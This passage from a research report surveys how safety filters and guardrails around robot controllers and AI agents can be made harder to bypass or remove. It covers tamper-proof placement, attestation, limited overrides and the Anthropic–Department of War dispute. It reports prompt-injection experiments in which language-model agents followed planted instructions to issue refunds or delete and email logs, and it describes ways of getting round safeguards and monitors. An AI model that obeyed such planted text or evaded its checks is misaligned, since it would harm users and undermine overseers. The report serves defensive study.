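| 3D docking (Hamilton) | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking (Hamilton) | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| Navigation (Yang) | No | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Navigation (Yang) | Yes | 99.0% | 92.7% |

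Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on the safety layer. With the same training method, some random seeds produced a dependent controller and others did not. The pendulum controllers probably stayed independent because their reward fell as the pendulum leaned, so the task's own reward trained them to avoid danger. In 2D docking, even penalised controllers lost more than a third of their successes without the layer. Their penalty was only 0.001 points per step, compared with 1 point for docking, and the researchers did not test larger penalties.

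Backup controllers that took over at the last moment produced less dependence on the layer than filters that made small corrections earlier, perhaps because the learner saw more of the consequences of its own choices. The controllers that did best without a layer were often those trained without one and penalized for actual violations, a method that is acceptable in a simulator but could wreck a real spacecraft.

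In the navigation task, the robot trained behind the filter without a penalty did worse than the one trained without protection, which had a 51.4% success rate. The unprotected robot learned from losing points when it crashed during training, while the filter prevented the crashes that the other robot could have learned from.

A robot trained with the penalty alone succeeded in 91.9% of environments, compared with 92.7% for the filter and penalty together, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the combination did better, at 91.7% compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. However, they report only one figure for each method, so we can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

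They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with the filter and penalty, then ran it without the filter. It avoided obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs with steps up to 30 cm high. These were demonstrations, so they give no failure rate.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a toolkit that adds shields to common training software. Averaged over five runs each, learners that trained with a shield committed far fewer violations than learners that trained without one. The paper does not test a finished controller with its shield removed, and training results alone cannot show how such a controller would behave. One unshielded controller eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava, so a good score on the task does not establish that a controller is safe.

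### Teaching the filter's answers to the policy

A filter that works well in training keeps the learner away from near-collisions, so the learner doesn't find out how to escape them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) addresses this problem in simulated teams of robots that share a space. Its learner assigns credit only to the actions the robots execute. The researchers also generate artificial near-collisions, calculate what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to imitate those actions. This method, called distillation, doesn't require any robot to enter a near-collision.

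A standard algorithm trained with the filter in place collided in 98% of episodes once the researchers removed the filter. The distilled policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes, 300 in each of six settings. The researchers' version of CBF-RL collided in up to 44% of episodes in the same settings, though Yang and colleagues designed that method for single robots.

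The distilled policies that received information about the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes. A local-sensing version trained with three robots could control teams of twenty but stayed collision-free only in teams of up to eight.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a policy can stray, for robots whose velocity the controller sets directly. The filter lets a robot's spare distance h shrink at a rate of at most αh, where α is a constant. If the policy never exceeds that rate by more than ν, and the robot starts in the safe set, it can cross its safety boundary by at most

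ν/α

For example, if α is 1 per second and the policy exceeds the permitted rate by at most 0.05 m/s, the robot crosses the boundary by at most 5 cm. A 10 cm margin beyond the boundary would then prevent a collision.

In practice, nobody knows the largest error a policy will ever make. The researchers therefore also bound the chance that a robot has collided with a given obstacle at any one step:

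C × (average of ν²) / (αρ)²

Here ρ is the width of the margin, and the bound assumes that the robot meets no kind of situation more than C times as often in use as in the training examples. If α is 1, ρ is 0.1 m, C is 10 and the average of ν² is 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical excess of 1 cm/s, the bound is 10% per step. The true risk may be far lower, but this guarantee is much weaker than the filter's. It also fails if the robot meets situations that the examples did not cover, which is likely if someone removes the layer to use the robot in a new way.

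### The case for keeping the filter permanently

Other researchers accept that the controller depends on the filter and plan never to remove it. *Safety Filtering While Training* says dependence is "not a problem" if the filter stays on when the controller is in use. In *FAITH* (2026), the task reward has no safety term, so the policy does not have to balance safety against performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not limit how well a controller eventually performs.

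In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a game where two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The policy trained and played behind the same filter, with no penalty for the filter's corrections. It won 76.5% of its simulated games and avoided violations in 90%. The best policy that learned safety and the task together won 56%.

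The researchers also added the filter to the rival policies after training. In this game, the filter made all of them safer, and they won about as often as before. In a version with one attacker and one defender, it cut the strongest rival's win rate from 68% to 46% without making it safer. According to Wu and colleagues, policies trained without a filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts them often. Training with the filter avoids that problem, but they did not test their own policy without the filter, so nobody knows how dangerous that policy would be if the filter were removed.

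### Does absorbing the limits make removal more likely?

If someone disables or removes the safety layer, a controller that has learned to stay within the layer's limits is usually safer than one that hasn't. This training gives less protection against other workarounds. A false distance reading misleads both the controller and the safety layer if they share a sensor, and commands sent straight to the motor bypass both.

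A controller's good behaviour could also affect whether people keep the layer. Fewer corrections give users less reason to switch it off, but a layer that rarely acts can look unnecessary, especially to a maker who has to find the computing time for it. For a team of 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' filter needs 16.9 milliseconds per decision, a third of the time available, while the distilled policy needs 0.6 milliseconds per robot. Yang and colleagues write that noisy sensors make filters hard to use on real robots. Both groups present running without a filter as an advantage of their method.

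The navigation results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Without the filter, the penalised controller's failure rate rises from 1.0% to 7.3%, and the unpenalised controller's from 1.2% to 61.3%. If q is the share of runs in which the filter is missing, their overall failure rates are

penalised: 1.0% + 6.3% × q

unpenalised: 1.2% + 60.1% × q

If people remove the filter in 5% of runs, the unpenalised controller fails in about 4.2% of all runs and the penalised one in about 1.3%. The penalised controller would lose its advantage only if its good behaviour led people to remove the filter in more than about 51% of runs. None of these studies measured how often people would remove it.

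## Which technical designs are harder to bypass or remove?

Training a controller to stay within its limits reduces the harm if someone removes the safety layer. Engineers also have six main ways to make the layer itself harder to bypass or remove. Few of these designs have faced people trying to defeat them, so the table gives the toughest test each has undergone.

| Design | Workaround it answers | Toughest test so far |
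|---|---|---|
| Check at the last point before the action | Another path | Live models that read planted instructions |
| Separate sensors, processor and power | False inputs | Proofs and calculations for an example network |
| Loss of function without the layer | Disabling and removal | Real drivers, who moved on to another trick |
| Detection of defeat | False inputs and unauthorised devices | Real car owners, whose devices Tesla detected |
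| Proof that the layer ran | Altered software | Tampering simulated by the designers |
| Limited, logged override | Permanent disabling | None |

### Placement at the last point before the action

The cart's filter is harder to bypass if it runs in the electronics that drive the motor, because every command has to pass through it. The safety firmware of the driving software openpilot works this way. If the filter runs inside the planning program instead, any other program that can send commands to the motor can bypass it.

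A software agent's actions pass through a similar last point where they can be blocked, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. When a tool writes a file or opens a connection, it sends the kernel a request called a system call. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts these calls before the kernel executes them, so it can block one harmful operation hidden inside a tool and let the rest of the tool's work continue. A system call shows which file a program is trying to access, but not why. AgentBouncer therefore has a language model judge from the task and the tool call whether the operation is necessary and safe, which brings back the risk of misjudgement. The model can also extend an approval to everything in a folder and its subfolders, so one mistake may cover many files.

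A check that runs after an action is too late to prevent irreversible effects. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) describes a guardrail that inspects a tool's output after the tool has run. This guardrail can stop a forged result from unlocking further actions, but it cannot recall an email or restore a deleted file. *Kairos* avoids this problem by applying file changes to a copy first and holding outgoing requests until the monitor has decided.

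Khan ran the most thorough tests of placement and found that when agent frameworks pause for approval, other actions could take effect before the user decided. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval took effect during the pause, and none of the 331 scheduled for later steps did. The problem comes from how the framework schedules work, so a faster human response would not fix it. Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel has three options: make the other actions wait, let some of them take effect before the decision, or have a separate component hold each one until the decision.

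Khan built such a component and tested it with a customer-service agent that read a support ticket containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. In 400 runs with four language models, the models proposed the refund alongside harmless lookups 121 times, and the unmodified framework executed it during the pause every time. With the external gate in place, no refund went through in any of the 400 runs. The gate added about a millisecond to each action that changed something.

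Because a developer can forget to connect a tool to the gate, Khan also used the kernel to block the tools from reaching anything on the network except the gate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time it tries to connect, instead of bypassing the gate unnoticed. These network rules do not cover shared files or memory, which need their own restrictions.

Khan assumed that the operator wants the gate to work. Someone who administers the computer could remove both the gate and the kernel's restrictions, and the tests did not cover that case.

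### Guarantees that survive a change of model

Makers replace the language model in an agent every few months, and users can often choose a different one. Replacing the model also removes any caution it learned in training. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) shows how to certify a shield once so that the certificate covers every controller that might run behind it.

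An engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether it has confirmation. Each combination of answers is a state. Logs of earlier runs then show how often each action in each state led to each next state. Because the logs are only a sample, the method considers every set of probabilities within a distance β of the observed frequencies:

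β = √[(2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)]

Here n is the number of observations used for that state and action, k is the number of outcomes the engineer considers possible, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. Up to β/2 of the probability may then move from safe outcomes to harmful ones.

Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the logs record it 1,000 times without harm. With 50 pairs and δ at 5%, β is about 0.123, so the method assumes that the action could cause harm up to 6.2% of the time. With 100,000 observations, this falls to 0.6%. If the logs contain too few observations, the method assumes the worst outcome on the engineer's list.

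The program then works backwards from the end of the task:

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over plausible probabilities q, of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

V_k(s) is an upper limit on the chance of harm within k more actions from state s. It equals 1 once harm has occurred and 0 after the agent has stopped. The program starts with every action permitted and forbids one at a time, giving priority to those the task rarely uses, until the limit for the whole task falls below the chosen budget. The formula assumes that the controller picks the most dangerous permitted action at every step, so the limit holds for any controller, including a hostile one.

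Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system, where the task was to change a file in a protected folder after getting confirmation. They defined harm as changing or deleting protected files without confirmation, or deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. They built the shield from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never caused harm. They then put seven controllers behind it for 150 episodes each: the scripted agent, and three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each at two levels of randomness. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out.

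| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The table shows the language models at their least random setting. At the more random setting, one of the two smaller models was unsafe in 84.7% of episodes without the shield. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, which is compatible with an average harm rate of up to about 0.3%.

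The largest model was unsafe only when attacked. It followed the planted instruction to the end in 31 of 39 episodes, and the shield prevented the harm by blocking the deletions. The middle-sized model succeeded more often with the shield. It usually tried to change permissions before it had confirmation, and when the shield blocked this and the model had to choose again, it often went back to get the confirmation.

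A simpler shield treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities. Because the logs contained no harm, it certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and a hostile scripted controller caused harm every time. Forbidding every action that appeared fewer than ten times in the logs was safe but ruled out 80.2% of state-action pairs, compared with 4.2% for Baheri and Wei's shield.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

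- The chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next.
- The engineer's list of possible outcomes is complete.
- Harm is permanent, and stopping is always possible and safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever model acts.
- The system executes only actions that the shield permits.

The researchers can partly test the first assumption on the logs. Their test detected the gap when they left out the fact about confirmation, but passing the test does not prove that the facts are sufficient. If the history can still shift the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the risk over a task of T actions can increase by as much as Tη/2. For ten actions and an η of 0.02, that limit is 10 percentage points.

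A user who only swaps the model therefore keeps the certificate, but one who also adds a tool or grants wider permissions needs a new one. The tests covered planted text and, in a separate grid world, a controller computed to be as harmful as the shield allowed. That controller caused harm in 1.0% of episodes, below the certified limit of 7.2%. This is strong evidence that the shield limits harm from a hostile controller, but it does not cover a person who sends commands around the shield or deletes it.

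### Separate sensors, processor and power

A certified layer still makes the wrong decision if its information is false, so engineers can give it its own sensors. They can also give it its own processor and power supply, so that a fault in the controller's hardware does not stop it. In a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, Wang and colleagues similarly warn that the part that acts and the part that evaluates can fail together if they share data and internal representations. *Physical AI* recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, since separate tests may miss a shared failure.

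In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) works out how much independence a monitor needs when it oversees a learned policy that manages a mobile phone network. Many of the monitor's measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker can easily control.

Suppose an attacker controls q measurements and the monitor has no information about which ones. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, a monitor that intervenes only when necessary can keep the network safe if and only if removing any 2q measurements leaves enough to determine the safety-relevant quantity. The number is 2q because the monitor must rule out a second explanation in which q other measurements are false.

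If one of the cart's sensors reads 4 m and another reads 8 m, the monitor cannot determine which is wrong. A third sensor that reads 4 m shows that the 8 m reading is wrong, provided that only one sensor is false. The cart would need five sensors to tolerate two false ones.

A sensor that nobody can influence is much more useful than an exposed one. In Al-Eryani's example network, three protected counters inside the base station raised the number of false measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Those counters alone were enough to determine the network's state, so every other measurement could be false. For the cart, one protected distance sensor would be as useful as any number of exposed ones. However, when Al-Eryani estimated the network's behaviour from data, an error of a fraction of a percent changed the calculated number of tolerable false measurements by a factor of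 three.

A monitor with too few trustworthy sensors can still keep the system safe by allowing for every possibility that fits the data, as the drone filter with two sets of measurements did. This causes unnecessary interventions, which an attacker can provoke by pushing the system close to its limit.

Protecting the sensor does not help if someone manipulates what it measures. Al-Eryani notes that a phone can accurately report a poor connection that its owner has deliberately caused, and no signature or encryption would reveal this. A car's camera likewise records a plastic face accurately. The paper also proves that a monitor cannot tolerate even one hostile agent if it reads only the messages of the agents it judges, because those agents control all its evidence. These results are mathematical, and the paper reports no trial with people.

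### Taking away the function along with the layer

A fail-closed design gives people less to gain from removing the layer, because the system then loses the ability that the layer guards. Factory machines use this principle. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 14119, an interlocking guard prevents the hazardous function until someone closes the guard, and stops the machine if someone opens it. In a trapped-key system, where a key passes between locks, a worker might have to switch the machine off to release the key that opens the door, then carry that key while inside so that nobody can restart the machine.

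*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that checks each change proposed by software agents that manage cloud computers. The cloud systems accept only the broker's credentials, so an agent can't change anything if someone removes the broker. Anyone who can issue new credentials can still bypass the broker, so the design moves the decision whether to bypass it from the agent's user to the administrator of the cloud systems.

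Some Tesla drivers tried to defeat the camera-based safety layer. Making it fail closed when the lens was covered handled the missing signal, but not the false signal from the figurines that some drivers used next.

### When stopping is dangerous

A system that stops when its safety layer fails is safe only if stopping is safe. Stopping is safe for an agent that edits files, so Baheri and Wei could make that assumption, but it is often false for machines that move.

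*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a separate safety system that stops a robot when it comes too close to an obstacle. The system's designers tested it on a nuclear inspection task and acknowledge that the robot may stop in a hazardous place. They suggest storing a route that a verified module could use to guide the robot back.

A humanoid robot may fall over if it stops in the middle of a step. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor in simulation to predict whether the robot's stopping routine can still bring it safely to rest. The robot could then avoid states from which it cannot stop safely, but only if the learned prediction is right.

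Road vehicles have a further problem, because a stopped car can endanger or delay other people. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reports that two driverless Waymo cars blocked a driver at an intersection for 50 minutes, until she called the police. The report doesn't show that a safety layer stopped them, but a layer that failed closed in traffic could have the same effect. Such stops may become more common as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes an expanding service whose cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared to handle.

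Even a rare fault matters in a large fleet. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, and each car's safety layer fails once in 10,000 hours, on average one car stops in traffic every day. To reduce the danger, engineers can design the car not to start if the layer is missing before a trip. If the layer fails during a trip, the car can slow down and pull off the road, provided that the backup controller can do this without the failed part.

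Failing closed also gives owners a reason to remove the layer. A machine that stops working because of a faulty sensor is more annoying than one that shows a warning, and a shop with an urgent order may remove the layer rather than wait for the repair.

### Detecting defeat

Machine designers have long assumed that some people will try to defeat a safeguard. ISO defines defeat as making an interlock inoperative or bypassing it in a reasonably foreseeable way, by hand or with readily available objects. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, recommends first giving people less reason to defeat the safeguard, then making defeat harder, and then detecting it when it happens.

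Coded switches make guards harder to bypass. An actuator on the moving part of a guard signals to a switch on the frame that the guard is closed. Many objects can trigger an uncoded switch, but a coded one responds only to a matching actuator. ISO distinguishes three levels of coding by the number of possible codes, with up to 9 at the lowest, 10 to 1,000 at the middle, and more than 1,000 at the highest. If all codes are equally common, an actuator from another machine has at least a one-in-nine chance of working at the lowest level and less than a one-in-1,000 chance at the highest.

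A code does not help if someone misuses the machine's own actuator or has an identical spare. ISO therefore also sets requirements for fastening actuators, and includes spare actuators among the readily available objects that designers must consider.

A plausibility test detects defeat by comparing signals that should agree. On the packing machine from the earlier example, workers open the gate about six times a shift to clear jams. If the machine records six jams but the gate's switch reads "closed" throughout, someone has probably defeated the switch. The control system can then raise an alarm or refuse to restart. A worker could get past this test by faking believable signals, but that takes more effort than faking a constant one.

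Camera makers can apply the same principle with a liveness check, which looks for signs such as blinking or natural head movement that a photograph or figurine lacks. A moving or more realistic face could still defeat a simple version. IIHS did not include artificial faces in its ratings, so the ratings do not show how well any car would detect them.

Tesla's remote detection of devices that unlock Full Self-Driving is the best example of a defense used against people actually trying to bypass it. The reports don't give the number of devices Tesla missed or the number of owners it wrongly locked out.

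Neither ISO's definitions nor KANBrief's advice gives figures for how much coded switches and plausibility tests reduce defeat on ordinary machines. The German surveys suggest that the type of safeguard matters, but they did not compare coded and uncoded switches.

### Proof that the layer ran

Someone can remove a safety layer by altering the software, without leaving any physical trace. To prevent this, makers can sign their software cryptographically and build hardware that runs only correctly signed programs. With secure start-up, each program checks the next one before starting it, beginning with code fixed in the hardware. If the safety layer has been altered, it fails the check and the machine does not start. This stops people who lack the signing key, but a maker can still sign a version without the safety layer.

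Remote attestation lets outsiders check which software a device is running. The device's hardware measures the software and signs the result, which the outsiders compare with the result expected from the approved version. According to *AI Identity* (2026), the trusted platform module, a common chip, records a computer's start-up sequence and configuration. A trusted execution environment goes further by running a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot alter.

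*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses such an environment to prove that an agent's guardrail ran, because a developer might advertise a guardrail but skip or change it. The developer puts a public program f, which contains the guardrail, into the protected area. The hardware computes a fingerprint m of f, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The developer then loads the private agent inside f, so that all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail.

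For a request x and a response r, the program computes a second fingerprint:

d = Hash(x, r)

The hardware signs m and d together. The user can calculate the expected m from the public code and d from the conversation, then check both against the signed document. If both match, the public guardrail code processed that conversation. The developer never has to reveal the agent's own instructions.

In simulated tampering, the check detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to the signed document and all 100 changes to the response. Guardrail checks and responses took 25–38% longer in the protected environment. Creating a proof took another tenth of a second, and the server cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

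A response with a valid proof can still be unsafe. In the same experiments, the content guardrail missed 46% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. The guardrail's code is public, so a dishonest developer can test the agent against it until harmful responses get through. If the agent can run its own commands inside the protected area, it may also be able to bypass the guardrail. For this reason, Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's part to text instructions.

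The proof also depends on trusting the companies behind the hardware. Jin and colleagues had to trust Amazon, which ran the protected environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that attestation shows only that the system started with the approved software, and is no more reliable than the protected environment and the list of approved versions. On a robot, attestation could prove that the filter ran, but not that the distance it received was correct.

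Most importantly, the proof only helps if someone checks it. Jin and colleagues designed it to protect users from developers. A user who removes a guardrail from their own agent has no reason to check the proof, so another party would have to require it. For instance, a bank could accept payments from an agent only with a valid proof, and an agent without its guardrail could then no longer make those payments.

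### Overrides with limits

Some work requires people to suspend a safeguard, and providing no official way to do so encourages them to find a workaround. An official override can limit what people may do while the safeguard is suspended and for how long, and it can ensure that certain people know about the suspension.

The override can allow only limited operation. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests modes for adjustment and fault-finding in which the machine runs at perhaps a quarter of normal speed and moves only while the worker holds a control. It also suggests locking the chosen safety settings and giving only supervisors access to override keys. In the companies studied, safety staff noted that the tools or keys for defeating the safeguard were easily available in more than half of the combinations of task and safeguard.

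In software, *KAIJU* (2026) limits overrides by impact level. Each tool has a declared level, and whoever starts the task sets the maximum allowed: 0 for a routine job that only observes, 1 for a human operator's normal work, and 2 for an explicit override. The language model cannot raise this maximum.

An override can also expire. If a worker needs the gate open for ten minutes six times in an eight-hour shift, a ten-minute override leaves the machine unguarded for one hour in total, while a permanently defeated switch leaves it unguarded for the whole shift, including when other people use it. *Agenra* (2026) makes each approval expire after one action by marking it as used before the tool runs. This does not check whether the reviewer judged correctly, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

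A log lets others see who used the override and how often. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate for software agents that keeps a hash-chained log, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could rebuild it from the changed entry onward, so the operator also needs a copy stored elsewhere. Designers can also look for frequent overrides in the log to learn which task the safeguard makes too difficult.

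None of these sources measures whether a sanctioned override reduces unofficial ones. DJI dropped its enforced zones partly because its unlocking system was slow, which suggests that an official override has to be quick. Someone other than the requester also has to approve the override. When a machine's owner is its only supervisor, the same person requests the override, approves it and reads the log.

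## What can protect the layer when the user owns the machine or the code?

Signed software gives little protection when the owner can install an unsigned version. The company comma.ai deliberately accepts this. It publishes the code of its driving system, openpilot, and anyone may change the code and run it in their own car.

Owners mount openpilot's device behind the windscreen of an ordinary car. Its neural network, the learned controller, works out where the car should go, and the device sends steering and speed commands to the car's electronics. As with Autopilot, the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake.

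### How openpilot limits its own model

Openpilot's commands reach the car's internal network through the panda, a component with its own small processor. The panda's firmware, the program stored on that processor, is a safety layer. The developers' introduction, *Welcome to panda*, says it enforces openpilot's safety rules.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, an undated comma.ai post about older hardware, describes how the firmware uses a yes-or-no variable to control whether commands may reach the car. The variable becomes "yes" when the driver turns on cruise control and "no" when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. The firmware also limits the commands it lets through. If it blocks one, the car merely loses some assistance, which comma.ai considers safe because an attentive driver can take over.

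The limits should give the driver time to react. According to comma.ai's *Safety*, which takes them from two international standards, openpilot needs 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 m sideways. If the sideways acceleration a were constant, this would mean

1 = ½ × a × 0.9², so a ≈ 2.5 m/s²

That is about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. If the neural network suddenly steered the wrong way as hard as the firmware allows, the car would reach the lane marking in about 0.85 seconds. If the driver looked away for two seconds, the car would move almost 5 m sideways, into the next lane or off the road.

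The firmware therefore protects only a driver who is already watching. It guarantees gradual steering and a working brake pedal whatever the model does, and openpilot adds a camera-based monitor that warns distracted drivers. According to the post, openpilot's functional safety does not depend on the neural network, so owners may change the model, the tuning or the sensors. Owners are asked to leave the driver monitor alone, but it was a separate program that the firmware did not include.

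This design comes close to meeting two of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, because openpilot's commands go through one component and that component is small enough to test thoroughly. It does not meet the third condition, that nobody can tamper with the monitor, because an owner can replace the firmware.

### What comma.ai's rules can and cannot stop

comma.ai therefore sets rules for forks, which are modified versions of openpilot. According to *Safety*, a fork must not disable or weaken the driver monitor or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration. A fork that changes the safety code may not use the openpilot name. It must also keep the full set of safety tests, add any that its changes require, and pass them all. If a fork breaks these rules, comma.ai bans both the fork and its users from its servers.

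Other developers have adopted the rules. One example is sunnypilot, a fork with its own community. Its *Prohibited Safety Modifications* also forbids changes that would stop the brake pedal from switching off speed control, or that would switch speed control back on automatically when the driver releases the pedal. It warns that violators lose access to both projects' channels.

These rules work best with people who want to comply. The tests catch a developer's mistakes, and the ban on using the name helps owners recognise a fork with altered safety code. A developer who wants to remove the limits can also delete the tests.

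The ban has little force because openpilot does not need the company's servers to drive, and owners can turn off the uploading of driving data. Apilot, a fork, was still available in 2024 despite the ban. Its users were told that comma.ai had listed it as unsafe, probably because of changes to the driver monitor, that a device would be banned if it uploaded data, and that the owner was responsible for accidents. Tesla, by contrast, could remotely disable Full Self-Driving on cars with unauthorised devices.

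Stricter rules may even encourage some owners to leave. On a forum for Ford owners, a Tesla driver with the username Free Charging argued that tougher attention monitoring in an open-source project risks pushing people towards forks that have no monitoring. This is one person's opinion, and comma.ai's rules include no figures for how many devices run such forks or how many it has banned.

### Models that users download

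Downloadable language models raise the same problem. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a suitable computer can run the model. The maker can also publish a guardrail, as Meta has done with Llama Guard, but it is a separate program that users can choose not to run.

Any remaining protection is inside the model, mainly its trained refusals, which stopped few of the automated attacks in the RoboGuard experiments. A user who has the weights can also train the model further until it no longer refuses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove and that nobody can recall the weights after release.

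Makers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the material with up to 300 million tokens of text. But they could still use such information if the user put it in the prompt.

Removing dangerous abilities from the controller itself is less promising when the controller moves a machine. A robot that can pour hot water into a mug can also pour it over someone's hand, so its maker cannot remove the dangerous ability without removing the useful one. The remaining options are limits in hardware, such as a motor that cannot exceed a safe force, or a safety layer that the user has little reason to remove.

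### Keeping the controller on the maker's computers

If the model runs on the maker's computers, users send requests over the internet and never have the weights or the safety layer. The maker can check every request, update its classifiers and close accounts. Running the model this way keeps users from deleting the layer, although they can still reword requests to get past it.

The same guardrail can stop far fewer dangerous actions when users can choose not to run it. Suppose it catches 89% of the dangerous actions it checks, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's experiment, and every request goes through it. It then stops 89% of all dangerous actions. If only half of the people who download a model run the guardrail, and dangerous actions are equally common in both groups, it stops 44.5%. But someone who intends harm is unlikely to run it, so it would stop almost none of those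 users' dangerous actions.

Hosting is a poor fit for decisions a machine must make quickly. If a reply takes 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 6 m before the reply arrives, and a car that loses its connection gets no reply. A maker could host a robot's planner and keep the collision filter on the robot, but the owner would then have physical access to the filter.

Hosting also makes customers dependent on the maker, which reads their requests, can change the model without their agreement, and can remove the layer. A customer who dislikes a hosted guardrail can switch to a downloadable model, so hosting protects the layer only while the customer finds the hosted model worth keeping.

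### The dispute over military use of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected to Anthropic's control over its language model, Claude. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work under contracts that ruled out two uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes these as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He argued that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that AI could turn scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

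These limits were contract terms, which a customer can break without touching any software. But Amodei wrote that the Department would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed safeguards in the two disputed cases. The company refused on February 26.

The Department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the Department's contracts. On March 6 the Department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the later court opinion.

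An official's memorandum gave as reasons Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". It also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which made the Department doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

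On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Department by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers any manipulation of a product that could deny its function to the customer, even if the intentions are good. The lack of a kill switch did not decide the case, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the Department cannot use an old version forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This is another case of the fail-closed problem, and here the customer fears that the maker will decide when the model stops.

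The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read the law as covering subversive or deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same label.

In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised that decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty caused by a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

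Neither ruling is necessarily final. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote in late November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

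### Other companies' terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department a day after Anthropic's refusal. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. The company does not supply models without guardrails or install them on "edge devices", computers in the field such as those on a drone. OpenAI staff with security clearances also take part in the work.

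OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it hosts the model and its classifiers can check whether the Department respects those limits. It is also confident that the agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons, since these would need a model on the weapon. That argument is weaker for a weapon with a reliable cloud connection. OpenAI's published contract terms allow "all lawful purposes" and prohibit using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or policy requires human control.

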